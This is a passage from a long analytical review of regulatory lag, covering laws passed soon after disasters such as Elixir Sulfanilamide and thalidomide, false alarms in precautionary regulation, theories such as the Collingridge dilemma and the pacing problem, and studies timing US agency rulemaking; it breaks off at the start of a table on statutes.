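The controlling dates are the weakest entries in the table. About 42% of American adults smoked in 1965, 21% in 2009 and 11% in 2023, so smoking had already halved when the act passed in 2009. Taxes, price rises, local smoking bans and public knowledge of the risk caused much of the decline.

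## Laws that came quickly and rules that proved unneeded

Asbestos, leaded petrol, car safety and cigarettes are well known partly because governments took so long to act on them. Some laws, however, followed a disaster within about a year. Carpenter and Sin (2007), in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, call it a commonplace among scholars that new regulatory statutes follow crises, tragedies or scandals. Three American laws fit that description, but somebody had started work on each one before the disaster. The same was true of the car safety act of 1966.

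### Three quick statutes

In 1937 a Tennessee company dissolved sulfanilamide, a drug that worked against bacterial infections, in a poisonous chemical normally used as antifreeze. It checked the flavour, appearance and smell of its Elixir Sulfanilamide but not its toxicity, because no law required that. The elixir killed more than 100 people, many of them children with sore throats. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine 1981) describes how reports of deaths reached the American Medical Association on 11 October, and how nearly all of the FDA's 239 field staff then searched for the bottles. They recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. The FDA could seize the drug only because its label was false, since "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol. If the company had called it a solution, the sale would have been legal.

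President Roosevelt signed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act less than nine months later. According to FDA's *Part II*, a history of the act, the bill had been stuck in Congress for five years. The deaths ended the deadlock and led Congress to require companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. The recall that limited deaths from the elixir took place under the old law of 1906, before the new act passed.

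Thalidomide was a sedative that caused severe birth defects when pregnant women took it. The German paediatrician Widukind Lenz told the manufacturer on 15 November 1961 that he suspected the drug, and the United States tightened its drug law eleven months later. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, had kept thalidomide off the American market. The FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations* traces the law to hearings on the cost of medicines that Senator Estes Kefauver opened in 1959. His bill was losing momentum by July 1962, and Tantibanchachai's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* reports that he alerted the press to thalidomide to revive the bill.

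The resulting law only partly addressed the disaster. Congress dropped Kefauver's price controls and required companies to prove that their drugs worked, but that requirement would not have stopped thalidomide, which was an effective sedative. Other provisions were more relevant. The American licensee had given the drug to about 20,000 people in loosely supervised trials, and the law gave the FDA more control over trials. It also required the agency to approve each drug explicitly. Previously, an application took effect after 60 days unless the agency intervened.

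The FDA approved about 46 new drugs a year before the amendments and about 16 a year in the decade after. But the agency later found that about a third of the drugs it had approved between 1938 and 1962 did not work, so some of the drugs the law kept off the market probably would not have worked either.

An explosion at a coal mine in Farmington, West Virginia, killed 78 miners on 20 November 1968. Congress had been passing mine safety laws since a disaster in the same county more than 60 years earlier, but West Virginia Public Broadcasting's *President Nixon Signs Federal Coal Mine Health and Safety Act* notes that most had loopholes or no money for enforcement. The Johnson administration introduced a stronger bill in 1968, but it failed, according to the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money. After Farmington, television showed the miners' situation to people at home, and widows and miners went to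 Washington to press for a law. The House passed the new bill by 389 votes to 4.

| | Elixir Sulfanilamide | Thalidomide | Farmington |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First reports | 11 October 1937 | 15 November 1961 | 20 November 1968 |
| President signed the law | 25 June 1938 | 10 October 1962 | 30 December 1969 |
| Time between | 8½ months | 11 months | 13 months |
| Work already under way | A bill from 1933 | Senate hearings from 1959 | A bill from 1968, which had failed |

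These times look short partly because they are counted from the disaster. The FDA's commissioner pointed out in 1937 that another new drug, dinitrophenol, had been killing and blinding people for some years. The coal act came 13 months after an explosion, but it also limited the dust that causes black lung, which doctors had first described in miners well over a century earlier, in the 1830s. According to e-WV, an online encyclopedia of West Virginia, Nixon signed the act reluctantly and weakened its enforcement through his appointees, and enforcement improved noticeably only after 1994.

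### Chlorofluorocarbons and recombinant DNA

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers used in aerosol cans, refrigerators and foam. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a paper arguing that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields people from ultraviolet light. Nobody had yet observed this. Oregon passed a ban on CFC aerosols in 1975, and federal agencies proposed a national ban in 1977, which took effect in late 1978.

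Rules for the other uses took much longer. In 1980 the EPA suggested limits that would have covered refrigerators and foam, but producers organised against them and the plan stalled. British scientists reported in 1985 that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 and agreed to halve their production of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Most scientists did not accept until after the signing that CFCs had caused the Antarctic loss. Later amendments ended production in rich countries by 1996, 22 years after the paper.

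If the models are right, acting from 1987 avoided 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts, according to a United Nations estimate cited by the Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013).

Recombinant DNA is genetic material that scientists have joined from different organisms. In July 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments, because altered bacteria might escape and spread disease. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the American research, issued safety guidelines about two years later, in June 1976, although no one had been harmed. The guidelines came at the stage when, according to the Collingridge dilemma, a technology is easy to control but its dangers are still unknown.

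The guidelines were narrower than a law because they bound only institutions that received NIH funding. Congress considered several bills to cover companies as well but passed none, though Cambridge, Massachusetts, wrote the guidelines into a local ordinance in 1977. The feared accidents did not happen, and NIH began relaxing the rules in 1978.

In both cases, independent scientists raised the alarm, and in Berg's case they proposed restricting their own work. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs and one agency funded much of the genetics, so officials had few parties to deal with. The EPA and NIH already existed and had relevant staff. Aerosol makers could switch to other propellants, and biologists could use weakened bacteria.

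Substitutes seem to have mattered a great deal for CFCs. The evidence against the gas was the same for aerosols and refrigerators, but aerosols, which were easy to replace, came under control about nine years earlier. But these conditions don't guarantee a quick response. Leaded petrol had few producers, a known alternative in alcohol and a public health service that had received an early warning, but it lacked independent research for forty years.

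### The search for false alarms

Acting early risks a false positive, a rule against a hazard that turns out not to be real. The opposite error, a false negative, leaves a real hazard uncontrolled. For the first *Late lessons* volume, in 2001, the editors asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution and received none they considered suitable. Hansen and Tickner looked for such examples more systematically in their chapter of the 2013 volume, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*.

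The researchers searched the literature, interviewed experts and listed 88 cases that critics had called over-regulation. They counted a case as a false positive only if regulators had taken mandatory action against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", which they set at 67%, that the risk did not exist. They relied first on reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then on national reviews, and on journal articles where neither existed.

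| Verdict | Cases | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would have raised another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

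Ozone depletion is among the 28 real risks. Critics were still calling it a false alarm in 1994, seven years after the Montreal Protocol.

The four false positives have little in common:

- **Southern corn leaf blight:** In 1971 the Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn in case a plant disease returned. It did return, but it did much less damage than the year before.
- **Saccharin:** From 1977 the sweetener had to carry a cancer warning, because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists later concluded that the mechanism does not operate in people.
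- **Food irradiation:** The FDA withdrew its permission for irradiated bacon in 1968 after animal studies suggested harm, and approved no new uses until the 1980s. Later reviews found irradiated food safe to eat.
- **Swine flu:** In 1976 the government set out to vaccinate the whole population against an epidemic that never came.

The swine flu campaign did the most harm. About 40 million people received the vaccine before officials suspended the programme over reports of a rare nerve disease. By mid-December there had been 107 cases and six deaths. The government spent more than $100 million on the campaign and paid $83 million in compensation. Hansen and Tickner think the decision to vaccinate was defensible, because the evidence at the time suggested that millions could die.

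They conclude that false positives are rare and that fear of them is misplaced. The count gives this some support. They judged the suspected risk real in 28 cases and absent in four, although critics had picked all 32 as examples of excess. But the 88 cases were not a random sample of all rules, so four in 88 is not an error rate for regulation in general. If every disputed case turned out to be harmless, the number of false positives would rise from four to as many as 36. Their definition of a false positive also leaves out rules that are far too strict for a small but real risk, which was one of the critics' main complaints.

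Some of the verdicts are debatable as well. Hansen and Tickner count the flavouring monosodium glutamate among the real risks, which many food scientists would dispute. They also suggest that over-regulation can be identified quickly, but saccharin kept its warning until 2000.

### Laws that follow panics

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that lawmakers usually err by making too much law too soon. In this account, a new technology provokes wonder, then fear, then legislation that protects large companies and soon goes out of date. The fear is often a moral panic, a sociologist's term for exaggerated public alarm about a threat to society's values.

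Dickinson gives many examples. After the printing press spread, the Catholic Church banned books and the English Crown licensed printers. Critics around 1800 said that novels made women idle and immoral. In 1899 a Brooklyn newspaper warned that magazines were spreading "brain-rot". In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for juvenile crime, and a Senate subcommittee held hearings on them. Dickinson also cites film, radio and video games.

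These episodes show that people often fear new media on poor evidence, but they don't show as clearly that fear produces law. The comics publishers adopted a code of their own to head off regulation, and Dickinson describes no statute against novels. Video game makers likewise set up a rating board after Senate hearings in 1993, and in 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent games to minors. Rulers did respond to the printing press with harsh laws, but Dickinson acknowledges that they were protecting their own power.

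Elevators are Dickinson's main example outside the media. The danger was real, because early hoists had often failed and killed people, but some of the laws were silly. Minnesota required licensed operators only in cities of more than 50,000 people, and New York barred women from operating elevators before seven in the morning. The response was not especially quick, since the first passenger elevator opened in 1857 and those two laws date from 1901 and 1919.

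Dickinson's stronger point is that existing law can apply before a specific rule is written. Courts applied the ordinary duty of reasonable care to elevators without waiting for a statute. Measuring regulatory lag up to the first specific rule can therefore exaggerate how free a company was to cause harm. Existing law works best when an injury is immediate and has an obvious cause. It did little for smokers, who sued for about forty years without collecting any damages.

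The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly concern different harms. Hansen and Tickner covered hazards to health and the environment, where researchers can eventually count the injuries. Dickinson's media cases concern morals and habits of mind, and critics rarely had measurements of those. Neither set of cases can show how often lawmakers make mistakes in the other field.

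### What selection does to a typical lag

The European Environment Agency says that most cases in its two volumes are false negatives. The second volume's editors chose topics with help from advisers who included members of the Collegium Ramazzini, an academy that the asbestos researcher Irving Selikoff helped to found. Choosing cases this way is sensible for learning from failures, but it cannot show how common they are.

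Suppose governments control half of all hazards in 5 years and the other half in 50, so the average lag is 27.5 years. If historians write about ten hazards and nine of them took 50 years to control, the average in their books will be 45.5 years. That is 18 years too high, even if every history is accurate.

Other omissions lower the figure. Averages leave out hazards that nobody has yet controlled, however long they have lasted, because their lag is not complete. The quick statutes are also a selected group, because people remember the disasters that produced a law. Several mine disasters before Farmington produced weak laws or none.

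Comparing how several countries responded to the same hazard can reduce the problem. Thalidomide allows this because Lenz's warning reached all of them at about the same time. The United States changed its law in 11 months. Britain set up a committee without legal powers in 1963, passed its Medicines Act in 1968 and brought it into force in 1971 (Olszynko-Gryn, Bjørvik and colleagues, 2018, *A historical argument for regulatory failure in the case of Primodos*). West Germany reformed its drug law in 1976, and the German drug regulator, BfArM, dates the licensing system to 1978 in its *History*.

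The United States passed its law before West Germany did, even though the FDA identified only 17 American cases and about 5,000 West German children were harmed. The Americans already had a bill before Congress and an agency that reviewed new drugs. West Germany had an industry-friendly government and no effective drug law, according to *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany*. For this one drug, the time from warning to statute ranged from under one year to about 15 years.

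## Explanations of why law falls behind technology

The United States tightened its drug law eleven months after Lenz's warning about thalidomide, but did not pass a law regulating cigarettes until 59 years after the studies of 1950. Scholars have tried to explain such delays for a century, and they disagree about whether the main cause is ignorance, opposition from industry, slow procedure or the speed of technology.

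### Cultural lag

The sociologist William Ogburn introduced the idea of cultural lag in his 1922 book *Social Change*. He argued that new machines and materials change how people live, and that customs, institutions and laws adjust only after a delay. *William Fielding Ogburn*, a summary of his work, explains that he traced most social problems to this delay. A 1924 review of the book, also titled *Social Change*, gives the example of families disrupted by industry, whose troubles lasted until governments developed compulsory schooling, juvenile courts and child labour laws. Ogburn's own test case was compensation for accidents at work. Machines had been injuring American workers for decades before the states began to pass lasting compensation laws around 1910.

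The idea describes the delay but doesn't explain why one law takes a year and another takes a century. It also suggests that law adapts to technology, though law sometimes changes technology. For example, American carmakers fitted catalytic converters because the Clean Air Act of 1970 required cleaner exhaust.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, offered a more specific explanation in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To prevent a technology from doing harm, people have to know that it is harmful and be able to change it. Early on, they can change it easily but know too little about its effects to justify doing so. Collingridge wrote that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

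*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee air pollution or lead in petrol. Today the harms are obvious, but so much else depends on cars that changing them is slow and expensive.

Collingridge doubted that anyone could predict harms well enough to know what to restrict. He advised people to choose technologies whose mistakes they could easily correct. He called a choice "corrigible" if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if the mistake does little damage before they undo it. Some readers nevertheless take the dilemma as an argument for restricting technologies while they are new, including Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who favours light regulation, in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma,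 Technological Determinism* (2018).

In practice this means keeping several technical options open and preferring many small units to a few large ones. Collingridge distrusted projects with long lead times, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure, such as nuclear power stations, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle. He also warned that a few experts can dominate a field, so that their errors go unchallenged. Genus and Stirling note that this became known as the "Kehoe problem", after the toxicologist whose threshold for lead was accepted by doctors for decades.

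Croy objects that the remedy depends on the forecasts that Collingridge had ruled out. Flexibility costs money, and developers cannot judge how much to spend on it without some idea of how bad their mistakes will be. In 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution from cars. Croy suggests a weaker rule, that at least some of the designs under development should be easy to reverse. This seems more workable, and it allows for degrees of ignorance. People in 1990 could predict the effects of electric cars much better than people in 1908 could predict those of petrol cars.

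*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, compares the dilemma with about forty years of experience. It finds that a new technology often does harm in a familiar way. For example, chemists can study a new engine's exhaust without foreseeing everything else about the engine. Regulators usually started late but tended to catch up, because the case for control became easier to make as pollution grew and engineers found cheaper remedies.

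Collingridge regarded nuclear power as the clearest example of his dilemma, yet its safety record has been good. The article puts the expected death toll from Chernobyl, the worst accident, at about 4,000, while pollution from American coal-fired power stations killed an estimated 13,200 people in 2010 alone. Engineers could build several layers of protection into nuclear plants, and only a few organisations ran them. Regulators have done worse with hazards that depend on how people respond to an innovation, or that come from a broad and poorly defined set of capabilities. Late regulation also works only if the damage is reversible, and it came too late for Asia's vultures.

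### The twelve late lessons

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons* volumes of 2001 and 2013 give a different diagnosis, in which officials often knew enough and failed to act. For the first volume, the editors asked the writers of 14 case studies the same four broad questions. European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons*, the chapter that draws the cases together, begins with when the first credible scientific warning came and what regulators did or failed to do about it. The other two questions covered the costs and benefits of those decisions and the lessons for the future. From the answers, the editors drew twelve pieces of advice for policymakers:

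1. Allow for ignorance as well as for known risks and uncertainty.
2. Monitor health and the environment for the long term, and investigate early warnings.
3. Look for gaps in the science and reduce them.
4. Help specialists in different fields learn from one another.
5. Judge a product under the conditions in which people really use it.
6. Examine the claimed benefits as well as the risks.
7. Compare alternatives, and favour diverse and adaptable technologies.
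8. Use what workers and local people know, as well as what experts know.
9. Take account of the values of different social groups.
10. Keep regulators independent of interested parties, but still listen to those parties.
11. Remove institutional obstacles to learning and action.
12. Act when there are reasonable grounds for concern, and avoid "paralysis by analysis".

The American inquiries into leaded petrol in the 1920s went against several of these pieces of advice, including those on real conditions of use and on alternatives.

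The European Environment Agency's 2013 volume includes nine histories of neglected hazards, such as lead in petrol and second-hand smoke. The agency concludes that in these cases the evidence was more than enough to justify acting much earlier. It blames businesses that were slow and sometimes obstructive, scientific establishments that resisted the warnings, and institutions that favoured the status quo and the short term.

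Cigarettes fit this diagnosis well, because the evidence was strong in 1950 and tobacco companies spent decades disputing it. But the method is open to hindsight bias, because the writers knew how each case turned out and could easily overrate the early evidence of harm. Bartrip made the same objection about asbestos. Leaded petrol partly fits both explanations, because officials in the 1920s had warnings but little proof of harm to the public. The industry then paid for nearly all the research, so it was partly responsible for the ignorance that Collingridge treated as a feature of new technologies.

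### The pacing problem and soft law

In 2011 the American law professor Gary Marchant described the pacing problem, the claim that technology changes faster than law, so the gap between them grows. He argued that technologies were developing ever faster while legislatures were deadlocked, agencies were taking longer to write rules and courts remained slow. The result is either outdated rules or no meaningful oversight.

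One of his examples, which he hoped was trivial, concerned the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. In 2008 opponents who feared it would destroy the Earth asked the European Court of Human Rights to stop it. The court refused to delay the start, and a spokesperson said a full decision could take several years.

Thierer, in an essay for The Bridge (2018), lists three causes of the gap between law and technology: engineers can combine cheaper and better components in new ways, the public quickly comes to expect the resulting products, and American government has become less able to adapt. As an example of the first cause, he cites the cost of sequencing a human genome, which fell from over $100 million to under $1,000 in about two decades.

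Dickinson describes how rulemaking now requires so many analyses and reviews that agency lawyers shape rules to survive lawsuits nobody has filed yet. By the time a rule takes effect, the technology it was meant for may have changed. Thierer (2022), in *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium*, cites a survey finding that 68% of US federal regulations had never been updated. That is only a rough sign of neglect, since an old rule may still work.

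Marchant's main remedy is soft law, meaning standards, codes of conduct, guidelines and similar measures that are not directly enforceable by law. In Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), he argues that organisations can write and revise these much faster than a legislature can pass a statute. Some of his colleagues had insisted 15 years earlier that only binding law could govern nanotechnology, but by 2021 the United States still had no law specific to it.

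Soft law works best when somebody can punish those who ignore it. Leading journals refuse to publish stem cell research that does not follow agreed standards. But when Marchant and a colleague examined 634 soft-law programmes on AI, they found that about two-thirds had no public enforcement mechanism. Marchant also concedes that companies are less likely to follow guidelines that reduce their profits. The carmakers' promise on automatic braking, which was also soft law, worked quickly but set a low standard.

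Like agency guidance, soft law does not end a regulatory lag, though courts may later hold companies liable for ignoring an established standard. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) proposes instead that governments regulate and schedule regular reviews, so that they can revise the rules as they learn.

### The closing window

Wansley argues in *Regulation of Emerging Risks* (2016) that agencies can also lose the chance to regulate while they gather information. A new industry often consists of small firms with no lobbyists or trade association, and few customers depend on its product. An agency could impose many kinds of rule at that stage, but it waits because it lacks the facts to answer critical comments, estimate costs and benefits, and defend itself in court. By the time it has those facts, the industry has grown, hired more people and organised,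 and can block the rule.

Customers can also make a technology harder to restrict once many of them use it. Few Americans had mobile phones in the early 1990s, so Congress could probably have restricted them if researchers had found that they caused cancer. Today the public would resist, even if the companies did no lobbying. Wansley is less sure that governments should act early to prevent public resistance, because that would limit what a future majority can choose.

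Wansley proposes letting agencies impose a temporary moratorium on a risky new technology while they run experiments on it. They could do this without ordinary rulemaking, and courts would have less power to review some of the decisions. The moratorium would protect the public and stop the industry from becoming entrenched. When the experiments ended, the agency would have to start writing a rule or lift the moratorium.

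The remedy would not suit every hazard. Experiments add little once the science is settled, and they may be impossible or unethical for catastrophic risks. If a disease takes decades to appear, a "temporary" moratorium that lasted until the results came in could also last decades. The full scheme would also need a new statute, which Wansley thought Congress was very unlikely to pass.

Wansley's example of e-cigarettes fits the argument fairly well, because by the time the FDA's rule took effect there was an industry to resist it. Leaded petrol fits less well, because General Motors, Standard Oil and DuPont were already powerful when they introduced it.

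The FDA's failed attempt to stop e-cigarette imports in 2009 also fits this explanation poorly. The agency acted early, and the obstacle was how the law classified e-cigarettes, not a lack of information.

### Old rules and new conduct

Categories are central to the explanation that Lyria Bennett Moses, an Australian law professor, had published four years before Marchant's. Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, objects to the image of a race, which treats law and technology as things whose progress somebody could measure. A technology causes legal trouble when it lets people do something that existing rules did not anticipate. An electric can opener needs no new law, however quickly it spreads. The trouble takes four forms:

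- **A need for special laws:** Governments may want to ban, restrict or encourage the new activity.
- **Uncertainty:** Nobody is sure how an old rule applies. The Illinois Supreme Court treated railway lines as public highways in one case and reached the opposite conclusion in another, and the railway won both times.
- **Rules that cover too much or too little:** American disability law protected people from discrimination over an existing impairment, but probably not over a genetic test that showed a risk of future illness.
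- **Obsolescence:** The reason for a rule no longer exists.

Better drafting can prevent only some of this. No lawmaker writing about a child's "mother" before in vitro fertilisation could have foreseen that one woman might supply the egg and another give birth. Bennett Moses therefore wants agencies, courts and law reform bodies to keep adjusting the rules after legislatures pass them. Kaminski (2023) makes the related argument in *Technological "Disruption" of the Law's Imagined Scene* that the way people use a technology can change the setting lawmakers had in mind.

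Dickinson instead takes similar problems as a further reason to rely on broad standards such as reasonable care. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a law from the 1980s, for example, came to cover far more activity as computers spread. In 2021 the Supreme Court rejected a reading that could have made it a crime to embellish an online dating profile. Fairfield goes further in *Runaway Technology*, arguing that law can keep up with technology and is often far ahead of it.

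Bennett Moses's account explains some of the odder episodes, such as the FDA's reliance on a misleading name to seize Elixir Sulfanilamide and its court defeat over regulating cigarettes in 2000. It does not explain the delay over asbestos, because the British government had the legal power to regulate the factories for 30 years before it did so.

### A useful lag

Thierer accepts that the pacing problem exists but suggests that for supporters of innovation it is more of a "pacing benefit". He argues that innovation makes people healthier and richer, and that slow lawmaking gives it time to develop. Some problems also disappear before the law reaches them. The US government tried to break up Microsoft in the late 1990s, and by the time the case ended, rival web browsers had emerged.

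Thierer does not want governments to abandon oversight. He accepts precautionary limits when a harm is, for example, highly probable, irreversible, catastrophic or a direct threat to life. Asbestos and lead would meet that test now. But in 1906 and 1925 people disputed whether the harm was real, and his test does not settle how much evidence a government needs before it acts.

### What each explanation predicts

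| Explanation | Prediction | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cultural lag | Law follows every major technology after a delay | Laws that regularly arrive before the technology spreads |
| Collingridge dilemma | Early evidence is too weak to act on; later, delay grows with the cost of replacing the technology | Strong early evidence, or quick control of a technology that is hard to replace |
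| Late lessons | Delay continues after the evidence is good, especially when powerful industries object | Equally long delays when nobody powerful objects |
| Pacing problem | Fast-changing technologies have the longest delays, and lawmaking has become slower | Long delays for technologies that barely change, or steady rulemaking times |
| Closing window | Agencies find it much harder to regulate an industry once it has organised | Strict new laws against long-established industries |
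| Old rules, new conduct | Trouble arises where conduct does not fit legal categories, at any speed | Long delays where existing law clearly applied |
| Useful lag | Many early fears fade, and early rules often prove unnecessary | Early warnings that usually prove correct |

Most of these explanations can be true at once, and they are usually hard to tell apart from the history of one technology, so comparisons help more. Governments restricted CFCs in aerosols years before they restricted them in refrigerators. Neither the strength of the evidence nor the speed of innovation can explain that difference in timing, but it supports Collingridge's point about the cost of changing a technology.

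The window for regulation can reopen long after an industry is established, as it did when Congress passed the car safety act of 1966 and the coal mine act of 1969. Wansley's argument may therefore describe ordinary years better than the months after a scandal or disaster.

Hansen and Tickner found few false positives, which weakens Thierer's case that the lag is useful when the harms are health and environmental hazards. Their review has little bearing on markets such as web browsers.

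Asbestos shows that the rapid innovation described by the pacing problem is not necessary for a long delay, though it may make one worse. Britain took a century to ban asbestos, even though the mineral did not change and its main uses were familiar for decades. Marchant's other claim, that lawmaking itself has slowed down, can be tested only by measuring how long governments take to make rules.

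## Studies that timed governments making rules

Marchant's claim that lawmaking has slowed down is hard to check because it is unclear when a rule begins. US agencies publish dated proposals and final rules, but officials may work on a rule for years before the public hears of it. Researchers have measured from the statute, the first public notice or the formal proposal. The usual time ranges from a few months to nearly eight years, depending on that choice and on the agency.

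### Workplace standards

In *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, timed the 58 significant standards that OSHA, the workplace safety agency, issued between 1981 and 2010. GAO measured from OSHA's first public notice that it was working on a standard to the final rule. The average was 93 months, or seven years and nine months. About 54 of those months came before OSHA published a proposal and 39 after.

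The slowest standard, on scaffolds at construction sites, took 19 years. The quickest, a revision of the exposure limits for hazardous substances, took 15 months, and a court later threw it out.

OSHA has to do extensive research before it can propose a standard. The Supreme Court has held that OSHA's standards must be technically and economically feasible, and other courts require the agency to show this for each industry. Its staff therefore have to find out where each industry uses a chemical and what it would cost to control it. They usually do this by visiting workplaces, but only where the employer lets them in. Designing a survey and getting White House approval for it takes at least a year. Officials and outside experts also told GAO that OSHA's priorities kept changing, so work on one standard stopped while staff rushed another.

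OSHA took an average of 70 months to issue a standard in the 1980s, 118 in the 1990s and 91 in the 2000s, which GAO did not consider a clear trend. It issued 24 standards in the 1980s, 23 in the 1990s and 10 in the 2000s. Most of the extra procedures that people blame for delay date from 1980 or later, so GAO's sample, which starts in 1981, cannot show how fast OSHA worked without them.

The average also leaves out standards that OSHA had not finished. When GAO reported, OSHA had been working on a rule for silica dust since 1997 and one for the metal beryllium since 2000. OSHA can avoid the wait by issuing an emergency temporary standard, but as of 2012 it had not done so since 1983, because it found the evidence that the statute requires too hard to assemble.

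### The ossification debate

Legal scholars began to use the word "ossification" for slow rulemaking at a conference in 1990, and Thomas McGarity, a law professor, made the idea famous in an article two years later. They argued that courts, presidents and Congress had each added checks on agencies since the 1970s. They mostly blamed "hard look" review, in which judges closely examine whether an agency dealt properly with the evidence and the objections. To protect themselves, agencies write ever longer justifications. Rules then take years, and some agencies issue guidance instead.

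Most of the evidence came from histories of single rules or agencies, such as Mashaw and Harfst's work on car safety. Yackee and Yackee tested the idea on a larger scale in *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012). They collected every notice-and-comment rule that the Department of the Interior proposed between 1950 and 1990. The department manages national parks and public land, protects endangered species and deals with Native American tribes. Its main agencies existed throughout the period, whereas OSHA and the EPA date only from 1970. The researchers matched 2,718 final rules to their proposals and counted the days between each pair.

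| | Proposed 1950–75 | Proposed 1976–90 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Final within 200 days | About 80% | About 40% |
| Final within a year | About 90% | About 65% |
| Time for 90% to become final | About a year | About two years |

So rulemaking did slow down, but Yackee and Yackee concluded that the evidence for ossification was weak because the department was still productive. It issued about 62 final rules a year from 1955 to 1975 and 94 a year from 1976 to 1990. Nearly nine in ten proposals became final in each period, and only 17 rules took five years or more. They based their standard for "too slow" on McGarity, who had described 1960s rules that took one or two years and complained about later ones that took five.

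They also suggested that some of the early speed was undesirable. The average National Park Service proposal grew from 1,161 words to 3,206. In one final rule from 1959, the department said only that it had considered "all relevant matters presented", without listing them.

An earlier study by the same researchers, from 2010, covered rules from across the government between 1983 and 2006. In that sample, rules that required White House review or an analysis of their effect on small businesses did not take significantly longer than others.

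Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, replied that the two researchers had tested the wrong claim, and admitted that supporters of the ossification thesis, himself included, had often stated it too broadly. Agencies issue thousands of routine rules without trouble. Pierce argued that ossification affects controversial, high-stakes rules, roughly the hundred a year that the White House labels "economically significant", so a sample made up mostly of routine rules would hide the problem.

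Pierce's other main objection is that the timing started too late, at the proposal. Courts reject a final rule that the proposal did not foreshadow, so an agency has to do most of the work before it proposes anything. The law professor Wendy Wagner and two colleagues had timed 90 EPA rules and found an average of four years before the proposal and one and a half after it. Pierce applies that ratio to the Interior Department and estimates that most of its rules really took six to eight years. This step is unconvincing because the EPA rules set limits on toxic air pollution, which takes much more research than changing the rules of a park, and Pierce gives no reason to think the ratio would be the same.

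The two sides also disagree about what to compare. Pierce says that judges were already burdening agencies before 1975, and that Supreme Court decisions in 1973 and 1978 partly relieved them, so comparing the years before and after 1975 proves nothing. Pierce prefers to compare against the years before 1906, when courts rarely reviewed agencies. In 1852 Congress set up a board to make steamboat boilers safer, and no court could overrule it. Explosions fell by 80% within five years. But the board dealt with one industry and a hazard that everyone could see, which may explain its speed just as well as the lack of court review does.

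McGarity told Yackee and Yackee that ossification means rulemaking is worse than it should be, even if it is no worse than it used to be. They replied that this version of the thesis may be impossible to test.

Pierce is right that contested, expensive rules are the ones that matter for regulatory lag, since the rules that controlled asbestos, lead and cigarettes were of that kind. The Interior data cannot separate such rules from minor ones, as Yackee and Yackee acknowledge. Their figures do slightly support Pierce. From 1974 to 1990, the Fish and Wildlife Service finished nearly all its ordinary rules within a year of proposing them, but fewer than 60% of its rules on endangered species, which are more often disputed and need more scientific evidence.

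But Pierce's evidence mostly shows that difficult rules take a long time. It does not show that they take longer than they once did, or that judges are the reason. Pierce concedes that nobody had systematically studied a large set of economically significant rules and calls this "a major gap in our knowledge". The 2010 study did find that rules with this label were no more likely to be delayed, but Pierce does not discuss that result.

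### Major rules and the White House

Public Citizen, a campaign group that favours stronger regulation, timed economically significant rules in *Unsafe Delays* (2016), using data going back to 1996. It counted from when a rule first appeared in the regulatory agenda, the government's twice-yearly list of planned rules. The average was 2.4 years, according to the study's press release, *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* (2016). Rules that agencies finished in 2015 had taken 3.4 years, and those finished in the first part of 2016 had taken 3.8.

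The average for any one year depends on which rules agencies finish in it, so these figures may not show that rulemaking was slowing down. If agencies clear a backlog of old projects, the average rises even if new rules are moving as fast as ever. Both years came at the end of a presidency, when agencies often try to finish what they have started.

*The Slow Pace of Rulemaking*, a post on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, reports from the same study that the EPA took almost four years to make an economically significant rule. Rules that began with an advance notice, an optional early call for information, took more than four years on average. The notice may cause delay, or agencies may use it mainly for the hardest rules.

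The post also estimates that formal White House review took between 3% and 9% of the total time spent making economically significant rules in the five years it examined. The true share is probably higher, because these figures exclude informal discussions with the White House and the time agencies spend preparing for the review. Even so, formal review seems to be a minor cause of delay.

Some delay comes from inside the agencies. Interior Department officials told Yackee and Yackee that colleagues saw the department's legal office as a "black hole", where drafts could disappear for months or years because the lawyers put lawsuits first. In 1959 the FDA began a slower, trial-like procedure to decide how many peanuts peanut butter must contain. The matter ended only in 1970, partly because the agency's staff did not consider the question important.

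### Statutes that order a rule

None of these figures includes the time between a statute's passage and an agency's decision to start work on a rule. Yackee and Yackee's *From Legislation to Regulation* (2016) looked at 390 statutes from 1947 to 1987 that gave the Interior Department new power to write rules, and checked whether the department had used that power to propose a rule by the end of 1990.

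| Wording of the statute | Statutes | Led to at least one final rule |
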